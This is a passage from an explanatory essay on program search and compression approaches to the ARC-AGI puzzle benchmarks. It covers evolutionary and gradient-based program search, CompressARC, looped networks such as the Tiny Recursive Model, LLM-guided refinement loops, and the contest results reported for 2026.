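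In one toy task, a linear network with 100 inputs had to learn to count the 1s in its input from only three examples. The correct weights are all 1, so a short loop can write them, and the search found networks that generalised to unseen inputs. Gradient descent can change the weights only along combinations of the three training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values in at least 97 of the 100 dimensions.

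The obstacle is time, because a search of this kind takes about 10^12 steps for a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, and about 10^21 for a 60-bit program with the same running time. Shaw and colleagues note that neither this work nor related theory has led directly to a practical training objective for large networks.

Evolutionary search can also minimise description length directly, because it needs only a score for each candidate, not a gradient. In 2022 Nur Lan and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks. Their genetic algorithm made small random changes to the units, connections and weights, and kept the candidates with better scores. The resulting networks were small enough to analyse by hand. Some learned to count or add, and the researchers proved that these work on inputs of any length.

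Discrete prompt optimisation searches for a short prompt for a fixed network. A simple version replaces one token at a time and keeps the change that most improves the results on the training examples. There are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is far too many to try but few enough to limit overfitting. If one of these prompts fits 10,000 random examples perfectly, its error on new examples from the same source is below 2.4% with 95% confidence.

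In 2024 Victor Akinwande and colleagues calculated bounds of this type for image classifiers that take text prompts, using a language model as the prior over prompts. For hand-written prompts and prompts found by greedy search, the guaranteed error on the ImageNet data set was often within a few percentage points of the actual error. The bounds treat the network as fixed, so they do not count the bits that describe it.

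### Searching for programs that solve puzzles

Much of the recent work on program search uses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules.

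*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, an evolutionary search for programs that compress a puzzle well. It contains no neural network, and hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

A language model can guide the search with what it has learned from existing code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe several systems built around a loop like this:

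1. The model reads the example pairs and proposes many programs.
2. The system runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
3. The model sees what went wrong and revises the better programs.
4. When a program reproduces every example, the system runs it on the new grid.

Jeremy Berman's version writes its programs in ordinary language. Eric Pang's uses Python and builds a library of reusable functions, which makes later programs shorter. A third system, SOAR, also trains the language model on records of its own searches, so the model gets better at proposing programs.

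The model can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. A random search would need about 2 × 10^90 attempts to find a particular 300-bit program, but sampling from a model that gives that program a probability of one in 1,000 would take about 1,000. Calling the model repeatedly is still expensive. Chollet and colleagues report that a refinement loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the price per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

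### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, kept gradient descent but restricted the space of programs. Their system, CompressARC, starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, with no constraint on what the program prints for the missing grid. If the shortest program has captured the puzzle's rule, it should fill in that grid correctly.

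Every candidate program uses one seed to draw random numbers z, passes them through a small network that gives each cell a probability for every colour, and uses a second seed to draw the colours. The first seed needs more bits the further z has to depart from pure noise, and the second needs more bits the less probability the network gives to the known grids. Both seed lengths have smooth approximations, so gradient descent can minimise their sum.

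CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. But a search through hand-written rules, with no learning, scored 40% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

CompressARC minimises only part of the program's length, because it leaves out the network's weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, while listing the cells of eight full-size grids takes about 24,000. Much of the preference for simple rules must therefore come from the network's design. Liao and Gu built it to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike unless z encodes a difference between them, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. The standard image network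 differed from CompressARC in both design and objective, so the comparison does not show how much compression contributed.

The search also fails sometimes. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre, and CompressARC stored the rule as a table of colours and directions inside z. In some repeat runs, z lost a necessary piece of information during training, and the system then usually failed to find the answer. CompressARC can also extend a pattern over short distances but generally not over long ones, as one might expect of a system without an open-ended loop. Liao and Gu say they would have preferred something more general, such as a neural Turing machine, but that such machines are hard to train by gradient descent.

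### What recursion contributes

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) returns to a network that runs in a loop. Its Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and 7 million weights, and keeps a draft answer and a separate list of numbers as working memory. It updates the working memory several times, revises the answer, then repeats both steps. Training scores the answer after each of up to 16 rounds. The model solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 21.0% and 0.0% for a network of 27 million weights that predicts the answer directly.

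*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence that weight sharing helps. A transformer with 32 separate layers solved 23.75% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the first attempt. One that ran four layers of the same width eight times solved 40.0%, with the same amount of computation and an eighth as many weights. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of training large unshared networks on so little data, since a 16-layer network twice as wide solved none at the first attempt.

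Loops are hard to train. When Gao and colleagues let gradients flow through all eight passes of a smaller, two-layer model, it solved 36.25%. Letting gradients flow through only the last six passes raised this to 39.13%, while using only the last pass lowered it to 22.5%. How many passes a network runs and how many it learns through are therefore separate design choices.

An earlier looped network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), suggests that part of the benefit comes from training. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and that eight rounds doubled it. But a model trained with up to 16 rounds and tested with only one still beat a model trained with one by more than 15 points, so the extra rounds in training had improved what the network could do in a single pass.

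The analysis *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) likewise found that Jolicoeur-Martineau's model reaches most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step, and that accuracy drops to zero if the model receives a blank or random puzzle code. As ARC Prize explains for HRM, the network receives only the input grid and a code for the puzzle, so training has to store the puzzle's rule in the numbers attached to that code and in the weights. In effect the code selects a program, but the model cannot apply that program to a puzzle it did not train on.

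Results on Sudoku give stronger evidence that a looped network can learn a procedure worth repeating. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a network to solve Sudokus in up to 16 rounds, using 1,000 hard puzzles and their rearranged copies. It solved 91.2% of new puzzles with 16 rounds and 96.7% with 64. However, the loop alone did not prevent memorisation. Without averaging its internal state over many steps, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones.

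A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned a general method. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single unknown cell, which a short program for solving Sudokus would get right.

These scores also don't require recursion over layers. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch and matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1. It still has a loop, because it writes the answer one token at a time and takes each token back as input.

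### The benchmark in December 2026

These small systems have improved steadily, but remain far from solving ARC-AGI-2:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Direct prediction | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' simpler loop | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Gao and colleagues' full model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
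| AlexNot | Not given | 13.33% |

The comparison is rough because the amount of training differs, and because Gao and colleagues count only the first attempt while most of the others allow two.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams with much stronger systems passed the 85% target for ARC-AGI-2 in the contest whose results came out on 4 December. The top score on the private puzzles was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

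*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a pretrained language model with 176 billion weights. Several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

The newer ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with no stated rules, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The winning contest entry scored 72.56%, and Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and the system trains no weights on the test games.

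Written memory also matters for commercial models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its context. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with a set-up that let it carry notes forward. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, though Faisal notes that this required a special test set-up.

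### Writing the program down

These results support having a model write a short program as text for an ordinary computer to run, instead of finding one in weight space. To find the parity of a million bits, the model needs to write only a loop of a few lines. The interpreter handles the repetition and memory, and the program works on inputs of any length the computer can store. Developers can also choose the shorter of two programs that fit the examples by counting characters, whereas nobody can determine K(f) from a network's weights.

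Chollet and colleagues extend this view to chain of thought, which they interpret as a program in natural language. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A longer chain lets the model do more checking and revising, even when the rule is short.

If a network outputs a program, the prior over its weights seems less important. The weights only have to make a suitable program likely enough to appear within a reasonable number of attempts, rather than compute the target function themselves. Running the programs on the examples then eliminates many of the wrong ones. The ARC-AGI-2 results are good evidence that this works on problems where checking a program is easy.

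But models still have to learn to write such programs through gradient descent. Frieder's model learned this in pretraining, and one selected submission in each contest track also used weights trained by reinforcement learning. SOAR improved by training on its own searches. If a model almost never writes the right program, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, and the search problem remains, though in a different space.

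The examples also rarely determine the program. If the only example turns 2 into 4, the rule could be doubling or adding two, and the two programs are about equally long. The model's weights determine which one it tries first. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the reasoning of current models still depended on how well their training data covered the subject, which is a much narrower basis for choosing programs than Solomonoff's prior.

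For some tasks, a written program also has to rely on a trained network. Nobody has written a short program that recognises dogs in photographs without calling such a network, and how the network handles unfamiliar photographs depends on its weights.
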